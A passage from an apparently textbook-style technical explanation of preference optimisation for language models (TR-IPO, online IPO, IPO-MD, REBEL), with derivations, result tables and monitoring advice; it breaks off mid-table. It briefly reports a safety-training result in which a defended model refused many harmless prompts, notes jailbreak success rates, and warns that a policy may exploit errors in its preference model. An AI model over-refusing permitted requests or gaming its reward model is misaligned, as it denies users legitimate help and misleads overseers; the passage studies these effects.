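The pull towards the original model therefore weakens with every update. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and unanimous judges, one phase at τ = 1 gives the better response a probability of 0.622, and two phases give 0.731. Ten phases give 0.993, the same as a single phase at τ = 0.1.

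Updating the reference also corrects rankings. If the reference favours the worse response by 8 and the margin is 5, the log-ratio goes from −8 to −3 in the first phase and to 2 in the second. However, training no longer stops by itself. IPO uses a finite target to prevent the unlimited gaps that DPO allows, but with repeated updates the gap again grows without limit, by the margin in each phase. The number of updates therefore becomes another regularisation setting.

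### Results for TR-IPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback: the base model after supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's Instruct model. They used α = 0.8 for soft updates and K = 32 for hard ones. GPT-4 judged the models' responses on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Model and benchmark | IPO | TR-IPO, soft | TR-IPO, hard |
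|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 17.8 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 30.5 | 33.8 | 34.5 |

The base model's score doubled on AlpacaEval 2 but rose by only 1.6 to 3.3 points on Arena-Hard, where the confidence intervals are about 2 points on either side. Part of the difference may come from how the settings were compared. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the IPO scores from an earlier study whose set-up they replicated, and did not rerun the baseline. For TR-IPO, they tried eight values of α and five of K on AlpacaEval 2 itself and reported the best settings in the table. The average on MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, hardly changed: 70.9 for IPO on the base model, 70.8 with soft updates and 71.3 with hard ones.

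Updates also helped DPO, raising its score on the base model from 18.2 to 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. The two losses therefore gave similar results when the reference policy was updated. This is expected if h stays small, because near h = 0 the gradients of both losses with respect to h have the same sign and are nearly constant.

The Pythia experiments directly compare TR-IPO, which updates the reference policy during training, with ordinary IPO. GPT-4 judged 500 pairs of outputs for each model size, on HH dialogue and on TL;DR summaries. The settings were α = 0.6, K = 512 and τ = 0.01. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that TR-IPO won and lost against IPO.

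| Model size | HH, soft | HH, hard | TL;DR, soft | TL;DR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 43.2 / 34.4 | 45.4 / 32.2 | 43.2 / 45.4 | 45.8 / 44.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 39.0 / 37.8 | 41.0 / 38.8 | 39.2 / 48.2 | 52.5 / 38.2 |
| 12 billion | 34.2 / 35.8 | 36.0 / 36.4 | 39.4 / 48.4 | 47.4 / 38.2 |

The standard error of each difference between wins and losses is about 4 points. On HH, updating the reference policy clearly helped only the smallest model. On TL;DR, soft updates lost at every size, while hard updates won clearly at the two larger sizes.

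Those two wins are hard to attribute to the update. With 73,396 training pairs and a batch size of 128, a single pass over TL;DR takes 573 steps, so K = 512 produces one update, 61 steps before the end. By then the learning rate has decayed to about an eighth of its peak, and the remaining steps contribute less than 2% of the learning rate summed over the run, which seems too little for a 14-point difference. Unless the listed settings are incomplete, ordinary variation between runs is a likelier cause. The Llama runs are better evidence about updating, since 478 steps at K = 32 give 14 updates.

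The best update speed also varied between experiments. On HH with the smallest Pythia model, K = 64 made TR-IPO worse than IPO (31.2% wins, 53.0% losses), as did α = 0.8. On the Llama base model, α = 0.8 and K = 32 were best. Training and generation became unstable at α = 0.9 and at K below 16, which are not far from the best settings.

### Why a smaller τ may not do the same

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested on HH whether engineers could start with a smaller τ instead of updating the reference policy, which should work if n updates are equivalent to dividing τ by n. They varied τ for models trained with fixed and updated references, measured the KL divergence from the original model, and had GPT-4 rate answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. At low divergence, the two groups scored about the same. As τ fell and the divergence grew, the models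 with a fixed reference deteriorated earlier, while those with an updated reference reached a higher peak score.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) later made a more direct comparison, using RLHF with a reward model. One version reset the reference before each new phase. The other kept the original reference and set the strength of the KL penalty to τ/i in phase i. This schedule did better than a constant τ, but the resets did better still. According to the paper, this is because a reset keeps the policy near the good region it has already found, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model does not.

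Convergence is the crux here. If π_(n−1) is exactly the optimum for τ/(n − 1), then for any reward r,

E_π[r] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_(n−1)) = n·(E_π[r] − (τ/n)·KL(π ‖ π_0)) + constant

The two objectives differ only by a factor of n, which Adam largely cancels. Any real difference in results must then come mainly from phases that ended before reaching their optimum, as nearly all phases do in practice.

Updating the reference policy during IPO training resets each pair's target to one full margin above its current gap. Suppose the margin is 5 and a pair has reached a gap of only 1 when the reference changes. Its new target is 6, measured against the original model, so it has 5 left to go. With a margin of 10 from the start, it would have 9 left. IPO's gradient is proportional to the remaining distance, so this pair's gradient would be almost twice as large under the larger margin. Pairs that resist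 training are often mislabelled or ambiguous, and updating the reference stops their shortfalls from accumulating. The drawback is that pairs that overshoot are also given a full new margin. A pair that has reached 8 gets a new target of 13, whereas a margin of 10 would have left it only 2 to go.

This account is my inference from the loss, and Gorbatovski and colleagues give a different one.

 

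They attribute the benefit to curvature, which fades under DPO as the gap h widens. They suggest that a policy has trouble recovering once it starts to lose probability on both responses. Setting h back to zero restores the curvature.

For IPO, their own appendix supports this much less well. With t = h − 1/(2τ), the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights is

2·E[t·∇²t + ∇t·(∇t)ᵀ]

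The first term vanishes as t approaches zero, but the second doesn't, as Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge. Because t is negative below the target, the first term can be negative, and its disappearance can then raise the curvature. Their conclusion that the curvature falls overall therefore doesn't follow. Under IPO, an update restores the gradient, which goes from near zero at the target back to −1/τ.

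The evidence on where the probability goes doesn't depend on curvature. In a toy problem with one preference pair and seven other possible sequences, ordinary IPO moved probability to the other sequences, while TR-IPO moved it to the preferred one. On HH, at settings that gave equal KL divergence from the original model, both the preferred and the dispreferred responses kept higher probabilities under TR-DPO than under DPO, which suggests that less probability had moved to text outside the dataset.

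### Replacing, averaging and merging references

Many pipelines replace the reference policy once per round, usually together with the data, but performance can then fall in later rounds if labels are noisy. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama 3.2-3B with DPO for three rounds on HH prompts. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and the researchers flipped 10% of the labels at random. With the previous policy as the reference, the win rate against the supervised model was 56.8% after one round, 61.5% after two and 59.7% after three. Without flipped labels, it kept rising, to 63.9%.

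One method builds each new reference by averaging the weights of all the policies so far. It learns the averaging coefficients from preference pairs while keeping the policies frozen, and adds an entropy bonus so that no single policy gets all the weight in the average.

| Reference for the next round | Win rate after round 2 | Win rate after round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous policy | 61.5 | 59.7 |
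| Equal average of policies | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Learned average of policies | 62.9 | 68.4 |

Part of the benefit of merging may be plain regularisation. Suppose each round moves the policy one unit beyond its reference, and each new reference is the equally weighted average of the original model and all the policies so far. The second reference is then at 0.5 and the second policy at 1.5. The third reference is at 0.83 and the third policy at 1.83, compared with 3 under ordinary replacement. By the earlier calculation, that is like dividing τ by 1.83 rather than by 3. Comparing merging with a run that uses ordinary replacement and a larger τ would show how much of the gain comes from merging itself. When Fu and Xue flipped half of the labels, merging made almost no difference.

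Other methods update the reference slowly or replace it only under certain conditions. *RealDPO* (2025), which trains a video generator, moves the reference only 0.4% of the way towards the policy at each update, so it would take 173 updates to cover half the distance to a stationary policy. *ATLAS* (2026) replaces the reference only if the new policy passes a check on a random sample of recent prompts with scored responses. Such a check addresses the problem in Fu and Xue's third round, where a policy that had got worse would have become the next reference.

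### Resets in long reinforcement learning runs

Since 2025, periodic resets of the reference policy have also appeared in reinforcement learning for reasoning models, where runs are much longer. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that the KL penalty gradually came to dominate the loss, until the policy hardly changed. It therefore periodically copied a recent policy into the reference and reinitialised the optimiser. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), citing Gorbatovski and colleagues, copies the policy at fixed intervals to shorten a model's reasoning without letting the policy move too far in any single stage.

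*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference late in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in a new language. Removing the reset and the KL penalty together lowered performance substantially, but it is unclear from that test which of the two mattered.

Reinitialising the optimiser is worth copying in IPO runs with hard updates. If most pairs are near their targets, Adam's running average of gradient sizes is small when the hard update abruptly raises the gradient. With Adam's usual decay rate of 0.999, the next steps can be more than six times their normal size. With the rate of 0.95 used in Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, they are only about 10% larger than normal.

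### Signs of a badly timed update

A hard update makes the usual training curves misleading. At τ = 0.1, a run that has reached its target has a mean gap of 5 and, if the pairs agree, a loss near zero. After the update the gap is 0 and the loss is 25, although the policy hasn't changed. Engineers therefore also need to measure the gap from the original model. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), which trains with DPO in several stages, gives each stage its own reference but uses the fixed base model for every evaluation, which keeps the margins on one scale.

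| What to log | Update too fast | Update too slow |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the current reference | Stays near zero | Reaches the margin early and stays there |
| Loss | Stays near 1/(4τ²) | Flat for most of each interval, with a jump at each update |
| Gap from the original model | Rises throughout the run | Rises briefly after each update, then stalls |
| New samples | Repetition or falling win rates | Little different from those of ordinary IPO |

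A loss that stays near 1/(4τ²) can also mean that the margin is out of reach. The gap from the original model distinguishes the two cases, because it rises quickly if the reference is following the policy too closely and slowly if the policy is barely learning. A fast rise does not prove damage, since the soft updates that worked best on Llama must have produced one, so the policy's samples also need to be checked. In one of Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs, with TR-DPO at α = 0.6 and τ = 0.01, the policy began repeating words.

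For hard updates, engineers can choose K from the largest total gap they will allow. If that limit is 20 and the margin is 5, the run can have four phases, which means three updates. In a run of 478 steps, K is then about 120. If the mean gap is still well below 5 at the first update, K is too short for the phases to converge, and the total gap will be below 20.

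## Sampling new pairs from the model being trained

Updating the reference policy does not change the preference data, so the policy keeps training on responses it may no longer generate. Online training also replaces the data. The policy generates new responses throughout the run, and a preference model or another judge labels them, so the loss applies to text the policy currently produces. However, each stage of training then shapes the data for the next, which can make the policy oscillate or settle on a single answer.

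### One step of online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues derived online IPO by using the current policy π as the sampling policy μ. For each prompt, a training step has four parts:

1. Sample two responses, y and y', independently from the current policy.
2. Ask a preference model for p, the probability that a judge would prefer y to y'.
3. Compute the log-ratio gap h of y over y', and take a gradient step on p·(h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p)·(h + 1/(2τ))².
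4. Discard the pair and sample again from the updated policy.

The second square is the IPO loss with the label reversed. Expanding both gives

(h − (2p − 1)/(2τ))² + p(1 − p)/τ²

and the last term doesn't depend on the policy. Each pair therefore has its own target, as a pair with many labels does offline, which answers much of the objection that IPO gives close and clear pairs the same margin. A judge that only names a winner also works, because its verdicts average out to the same target, but the gradient is noisier.

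The code treats the two sampled responses as fixed text, so no gradient passes through the sampling. If one did, the optimiser could reduce the loss by making low-loss pairs more likely instead of correcting the gaps in other pairs. For example, it could favour pairing a good response with a much worse one when their gap is already at its target.

An offline loss does not control the probability of responses outside the dataset. With online sampling, responses that become more likely soon appear in the training pairs. The squared penalty on h then also covers the policy's own responses, so τ again sets the weight of a true KL penalty. Online sampling requires generating responses at every step. Calandriello and colleagues used 16 accelerator chips for online runs and 8 for offline ones, and 20,000 steps took about a day.

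### The policy as its own opponent

With a fixed sampling policy μ, the IPO loss is lowest at π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ), where p(y ≻ μ) is the average win rate of y against responses from μ. Online IPO treats its own samples as fixed data, so its gradient is zero only when π already minimises the loss on those samples. Putting π in the place of μ gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ)

This is a fixed-point condition, because π appears on both sides.

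The condition also describes the solution of a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that its response beats the other player's, minus τ times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus τ times the other's. The two payoffs add up to 1. Neither player can change the other's KL divergence, so the best reply to a fixed opponent is the offline IPO solution with that opponent as μ. The fixed-point condition therefore means that π is the best reply to itself. If both players use π, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

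In practice, the equilibrium limits how badly the policy can lose. For any rival policy π',

p(π' ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 + τ·[KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

A rival policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time only if it is further from the reference. At τ = 0.1, a rival whose KL divergence from the reference is larger by 1 can win at most 60% of comparisons. Offline IPO doesn't provide this guarantee, because it optimises against whatever produced the responses in the dataset. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, note that the equilibrium is unique and that several later algorithms, including EGPO, aim to reach it. Other self-play methods, such as SPPO and INPO, set the target for the gap differently.

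Calandriello and colleagues prove that, on average, an online IPO step points in the same direction as a self-play step, in which the policy is updated to increase its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. Online IPO is therefore reinforcement learning in expectation, with the win rate against the current policy as the reward. The two steps differ in their noise because each IPO pair adjusts the probabilities of two responses instead of one.

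Online DPO doesn't have this property. With two possible responses, it shares a stationary point with the game only if judges are evenly split between them. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF solution is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO.

### Mixing the reference into the sampler

IPO-MD, also from Calandriello and colleagues, keeps the online IPO loss but draws both responses from a mixture of the policy and the reference:

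μ(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ν)·π_ref(y)^ν

The weight ν is 0 for online IPO and 1 for sampling from the reference alone. The idea of mixing the policy with the reference comes from Nash-MD, an earlier reinforcement learning method in which the policy plays against such a mixture. IPO-MD and Nash-MD have the same fixed points, although their gradients differ when ν is above 0.

At the fixed point, the trained policy is the best reply to the mixture. The mixture is the Nash equilibrium of the original game with τ replaced by τ/(1 − ν). Calandriello and colleagues tried ν = 0.125 and ν = 0.25, which multiply τ by only 1.14 and 1.33, so the opponent differs little from the one in online IPO.

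Sampling exactly from this mixture is infeasible because normalising it requires a sum over every possible response, so the practical version mixes one token at a time. At each position, both models compute log-probabilities for the next token, and the code averages them with weights 1 − ν and ν and samples from the normalised result. This gives a different distribution over whole responses, because the normalising constant at each position depends on the tokens so far. The constant is smallest where the two models disagree most, so responses that pass through such points get more probability than under the exact mixture. Mixing by token requires running the reference model during generation as well as in the loss.

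### Results on summarisation

Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods using the 770-million-parameter policy described earlier. The labels came from a 3-billion-parameter preference model trained on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The prompts for policy training came from XSum, a dataset of news articles, so the preference model labelled a different kind of text from the kind it was trained on. After choosing settings, they trained each method with three random seeds and had PaLM 2 compare every pairing of seeds on 2,000 prompts. The table gives the average percentage of comparisons that the method in the row won, with the standard deviation across pairings in brackets.

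| | Online DPO | Online SLiC | Nash-MD | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8 (3.8) | 60.8 (2.5) | 62.1 (3.0) | 79.1 (1.2) |
| IPO-MD | 60.0 (2.8) | 59.4 (2.0) | 60.8 (2.6) | 77.8 (0.4) |

Online IPO beat online DPO by 60.8% to 39.2%. Its win rate against IPO-MD was 51.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so those two methods were indistinguishable.

The margin over reinforcement learning is the least informative number. The reinforcement learning checkpoint came from a search based on performance after 10,000 steps. For the other methods, the researchers could use any checkpoint up to 30,000 steps, and they selected the ones that did best against that same reinforcement learning policy.

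IPO-MD and Nash-MD have the same fixed point at a given ν and τ, so IPO-MD's 61% win rate against Nash-MD probably reflects how well each method optimises, or how well the search suited it. IPO-MD may have an advantage because it adjusts two responses per comparison. Calandriello and colleagues read the results as a sign that IPO and IPO-MD came closer to the equilibrium, but beating four other methods is a weak test of that. The evidence also comes from a single task and a model that is small by current standards.

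### Later uses

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in safety training. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, they trained an attacker and a defender together in a system called AdvGame. The attacker rewrites requests so that the defender will mistake harmful ones for harmless ones, or the reverse. The defender should help with harmless requests and steer harmful ones towards safe information. Each model writes pairs of texts, a judge model picks a winner from each pair, and the attacker and defender both learn from the results.

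One version of AdvGame uses IPO-MD with a different sampler. It generates text from a running average of the policy's weights, whereas IPO-MD mixes the policy's probabilities with the reference's. The average starts at the reference, but the reference's influence fades during training. If training converges, the average converges to the policy, and the fixed point is that of online IPO rather than IPO-MD.

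The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. The last three columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Loss and sampler | Arena-Hard | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.5 | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Squared loss, averaged weights | 64.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 |
| Logistic loss, averaged weights | 61.3 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
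| Logistic loss, current policy | 60.6 | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The choice of sampler mattered far more than the loss. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model sampling from its latest weights overfits to recent changes, though they did not test this explanation separately. They also tried a judge that scored each response separately and preferred the one with the higher score. With the logistic loss, this raised the success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 30.8%, so the source of the labels also matters.

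The safety figures leave out refusals of harmless requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the logistic version complied with 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8% before training.

The averaged sampler's update rate is unclear, so it is worth checking before copying the method. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means keeping 95% of the old average at each step, so that the sampler trails the policy by about 19 steps. But their formula, taken literally, gives 95% of the weight to the new policy. The sampler would then be almost the same as the current policy, and its large effect would be hard to explain.

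Horwitz and colleagues change the game's reward from the average win rate to a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. They do this because a response that ties with everything has the same average win rate as one that always beats half its opponents and always loses to the rest. They prove that training one policy against itself still finds the equilibrium, and they report better safety win rates with no statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

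### How the sampler changes the ranking

The sampler matters even if engineers collect the data once and never update it. With a uniform reference policy, IPO ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampler's responses. Suppose response a beats b and c with probability 0.6 each, while b always beats c. Response a is favoured in both of its head-to-head comparisons, but IPO can still rank b above it if the sampler produces c often enough.

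| Share of a, b and c in the samples | Win rate of a | Win rate of b | Win rate of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Uniform sampling ranks b first because b beats c so often. The win rate of a exceeds that of b by 0.1 minus half of c's share of the samples, so a ranks first whenever that share is less than a fifth.

With only two responses, the choice of sampler makes no difference. If the first response beats the second with probability p, its win rate exceeds the second's by p − 1/2 against either response, and so against any mixture of them. Tests on two responses therefore can't reveal the sampler's effect.

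Chen and colleagues prove that this problem can arise with any fixed sampler. For each one, there are preferences under which one response beats every other head to head but IPO doesn't give it the highest probability. A sampler chosen to suit the preferences can fix this. If nearly all the samples are copies of the overall winner, the winner ties with them and every other response loses to them. But the paper also gives an example with four responses and a consistent order from best to worst, in which no sampler makes IPO reproduce the whole order.

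These failures don't occur when preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Such preferences satisfy strong transitivity, which means that if i is better than j and j is better than k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. IPO then preserves the order under every sampler. The three-response example violates strong transitivity because a beats c only 60% of the time, even though b always beats c.

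The sampler affects how strongly the policy favours the best responses. Take three responses with Bradley-Terry rewards of 1, 0 and −4. The top two beat the third almost every time, so comparisons with it barely separate them. Under uniform sampling at τ = 0.1 and with a uniform reference, IPO makes the first response 4.8 times as likely as the second. If the three are instead sampled with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the ratio rises to 8.1. Chen and colleagues prove that moving samples towards better responses widens such gaps under certain conditions on the preferences. This separates good responses more clearly but makes the policy's output less varied.

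Horwitz and colleagues separate two roles of the sampler, which are supplying the pair (y, y') and supplying the opponents that determine each response's win rate. If the loss uses the win rates directly, the opponents determine the solution, and the pair distribution affects only how fast training corrects each response, provided it covers all of them. In ordinary IPO, the two responses in a pair are each other's opponents, so changing the sampler changes both the pairs and the opponents.

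### Repeated rounds

Many teams train in rounds: they sample from the current model, label the pairs, train, and start again, sometimes with a new reference. Chen and colleagues model this by solving IPO exactly in each round. Let λ be the share of responses that come from the current policy π_t, with the rest from a fixed source π_0, so that μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0. Let s be the weight of the current policy in the reference. The update is then

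π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y)^s·π_ref(y)^(1 − s)·exp(p(y ≻ μ_t)/τ)

Here π_ref is the original reference, which keeps a weight of 1 − s in every round. Soft and hard updates do not keep the original reference at a fixed weight, so over a long run they behave more like s = 1.

Repeated rounds work well in the three-response example. The table shows rounds starting from a uniform policy with τ = 0.1, λ = 1 and s = 0, so each round takes all its data from the latest policy and keeps the original reference.

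| Round | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Limit | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The first round favours b but nearly eliminates c, so b then gains little from beating c. From the second round on, a leads. Further rounds converge to the equilibrium that online IPO is designed to reach. But when τ is above about 0.43, c keeps more than a fifth of the probability and b stays first.

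### When the rounds never settle

Now suppose that preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and that each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + e. If the policy leans towards rock, the next round's data contain more rock, so paper wins more often and gains probability. Scissors gains in the round after that. The uniform policy is a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues prove that the policy swings around it without converging if

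s² + λ²e²/(3τ²) > 1

The next table gives the left-hand side for e = 0.25, where each response beats the next one 75% of the time. Small swings die out when the left-hand side is below 1.

| s | λ | τ | τ(1 − s) | Left-hand side | Small swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.08 | grow |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | die out |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.33 | grow |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.83 | die out |

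Halving the share of fresh samples stabilises the first case. Chen and colleagues also recommend a smaller s, which is right if τ stays the same. But raising s at a fixed τ also weakens the long-run pull of the original model. At any fixed point, the update rule gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(p(y ≻ μ)/(τ(1 − s)))

so the effective regularisation strength is τ(1 − s). The first and last rows of the table share an effective strength of 0.1, yet only the last is stable. A reference that follows the policy most of the way can therefore be safer than a fixed one, if engineers raise τ to compensate and the original model keeps some weight. Each round then moves the policy only part of the way to its best reply.

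Small gradient steps help for the same reason. Horwitz and colleagues prove that extragradient, which takes a trial step before each real one, converges to the equilibrium in a game with ordinary average win rates, even when preferences are cyclic. The proof assumes a table of scores and suitably small steps, so it doesn't guarantee that a language model will converge.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences:

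s + λ‖A‖/(2τ) < 1

A is the matrix of preference probabilities minus one half, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the cycle above, ‖A‖ is 0.43. With s = 0 and λ = 1, convergence is guaranteed when τ is above 0.22, although small swings already die out above 0.14. For n possible responses, Chen and colleagues prove that ‖A‖ is at most (n − 1)/2. With 1,000 responses, a τ of 250 guarantees convergence whatever the preferences, but at that value IPO hardly changes the policy. We can use the condition to see which settings make rounds more stable, but not to choose τ for a language model.

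### When the policy settles on one answer

Consistent preferences don't cause cycles, but they can make the model collapse onto a single response. If s = 1, each round adds to the gaps from the previous one, as with repeated hard updates on fixed data. Chen and colleagues prove that, under a strict form of strong transitivity, all the probability eventually goes to the best response.

If s is below 1, the gaps stay finite, and the odds between two responses can differ from their odds under the original reference by a factor of at most exp(1/(τ(1 − s))). With τ = 1, this limit is about 2.7 when s = 0 and about 22,000 when s = 0.9. Starting from a more varied reference doesn't remove the tendency to concentrate.

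According to Chen and colleagues' theorem, collapse becomes more severe as λ/(τ(1 − s)) grows, which would make fresh samples one of the causes. The λ appears to be a mistake, because their proof multiplies the difference in win rates by λ/τ, whereas the update rule multiplies it by 1/τ. Even with λ = 0, a small enough τ(1 − s) concentrates the policy. Their simulations are also evidence against including λ. When they varied it separately, a larger share of fresh samples slightly raised the final entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability. One possible reason is that comparisons with mid-ranked opponents separate the best response from the worst more clearly than comparisons with the best response do, and on-policy data contain fewer mid-ranked opponents.

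The simulations iterate the formula without training a language model. Chen and colleagues took sets of four responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score each response on five qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity. For each pair of responses, they picked one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive sets and 118 cyclic ones, and they ran 3,000 rounds on each.

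With cyclic preferences, the swings grew larger on average as s or λ/τ increased. With strongly transitive preferences, entropy fell to nearly zero. λ stayed at 0.5 in these main experiments, so λ/τ changed only because τ did. The cyclic sets don't show how common cycles are among real judges, because choosing a different quality for each pair can create a cycle even when the scores on each individual quality are consistent.

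### What to limit and monitor

The most important limit is on the total distance from the original model. Engineers who mix the original reference into each new one can set this limit through τ(1 − s). Those who copy the policy into the reference have no such limit, so they need to cap the number of rounds. Reducing the share of fresh samples remedies swings, but these results give no reason to expect it to prevent collapse.

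The training loss is a poor measure of progress in online runs because the pairs keep changing. As a policy collapses, its two responses to each prompt become alike, so p approaches one half and h approaches zero. The online loss then approaches 1/(4τ²), or 25 at τ = 0.1, which is also the loss at the start of an offline run. A loss near that value can therefore mean either that the policy has barely learned or that it has collapsed.

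Engineers need to measure diversity separately, and can do so by sampling several responses to a fixed set of prompts after each round and counting how many are distinct. An even easier check is the share of training pairs whose two responses are identical and which therefore contribute no gradient.

To detect swings, each new policy should be compared with several older checkpoints as well as the latest one, because in a cycle every policy can beat its predecessor and still lose to one from a few rounds earlier. These comparisons should use a judge that was not involved in training, since the policy may have learned to exploit errors in the preference model that labelled its data.

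## Replacing the fixed margin with a measured difference in reward

A binary label shows which response won but not by how much, so IPO gives a narrow win and a clear one the same target. If a reward model or an automatic checker scores each response, the loss can use the difference between the two scores as the target. REBEL is the best-known method of this kind. Since 2025, researchers have used similar squared losses to train reasoning models, usually on one response at a time instead of pairs.

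### Deriving REBEL

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, treat training as a series of limited steps. Each step starts from the current policy π_t and solves

maximise over π: E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_t)

This is the RLHF objective with π_t as the reference and 1/η in the place of τ, so a larger η allows a larger step. The solution has the usual closed form:

π_(t+1)(y|x) = π_t(y|x)·exp(η·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

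As in DPO, solving this for the reward and taking the difference between two responses, y and y', removes Z(x). At the optimum, the reward difference therefore equals h/η, where h is the log-ratio gap of y over y' measured against π_t. REBEL has the rewards already, so it doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model and penalises the squared error in this equation:

L_REBEL = (h/η − [r(x, y) − r(x, y')])²

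One round has four steps:

1. Sample y from π_t, and y' from π_t or from another source such as an existing dataset.
2. Score both responses.
3. Minimise the loss over all the pairs, with π_t frozen.
4. Make the result the new π_t.

IPO is a special case. Put the winner first, set every reward difference to 1/2 and let η = 1/τ. The loss becomes

(τh − 1/2)² = τ²·(h − 1/(2τ))²

which is the IPO loss times a constant, with π_t as the reference. With the loser first, the difference is −1/2, h changes sign and the loss is the same.

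The table compares the two methods on a pair with rewards of 0.8 and 0.3 and on a closer pair. The two responses in each pair start with equal probability.

| Rewards | η | Target gap under REBEL | Better response's probability | Target gap under IPO, τ = 1/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 0.993 | 5 |
| 0.8 and 0.75 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.512 | 0.5 |
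| 0.8 and 0.75 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 5 |

The rewards in the first pair differ by exactly 1/2, so REBEL and IPO have the same target for it. For the second pair, IPO's target is ten times the difference in reward.

REBEL's target is also correct for each pair separately. IPO's single label is valid only on average over independent draws from μ, so pairing the best response with the worst changes the optimum. Under REBEL, engineers can pair responses this way without changing the optimum, if the scores are accurate.

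Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even when the regression fits imperfectly. After T rounds, at least one of the policies has an average reward at most about √(1/T) + √(C·ε) below that of any chosen comparison policy. Here ε is the average squared error of the regression, and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that y' is sampled from. The sampled pairs therefore still have to cover good responses.

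### Noisy scores

The value that minimises an average squared error is the mean of the targets. Suppose the measured difference in reward is d + ε, where d is the true difference and the noise ε averages zero for that pair. Then

E[(h/η − d − ε)²] = (h/η − d)² + Var(ε)

The noise adds a constant, and the best gap is still η·d. Scores only have to be unbiased.

Converting the scores into labels loses this property. Suppose the true difference is 0.5 and the noise is normally distributed. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the better response almost always gets the higher score, and IPO's target gap at τ = 1 is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 1, the better response gets the higher score only 69% of the time, and IPO's target gap falls to 0.19. REBEL's target gap at η = 1 is 0.5 in both cases.

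Gao and colleagues use the same property to train on preferences that no single reward can describe, such as cyclic ones. They draw a third response y'' from the current policy π_t, compare y and y' with it, and use the difference between the two results as the target. The mean of this target is the difference between the win rates of y and y' against π_t. EGPO, described earlier, builds its target the same way.

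The paper defines a preference score as 2p − 1, where p is the probability of winning, but suggests substituting raw outcomes of 0 or 1 when only those are available. This substitution halves the average target, so η has to double to keep the same step size.

As with single labels, unbiased noise averages out only if the network treats similar pairs alike. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored responses as the pair also introduces bias. If five responses are equally good and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest and lowest scores differ by 2.3 on average, although the true difference is zero. Scoring the selected pair again with an independent judge would remove this bias.

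### REBEL's results

Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model of the same size as the policy. GPT-4 compared 600 of the summaries with ones written by people. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each method won. PPO is the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Iterative DPO samples new pairs and updates its reference as REBEL does, but it uses only the order of the two reward scores.

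| Method | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
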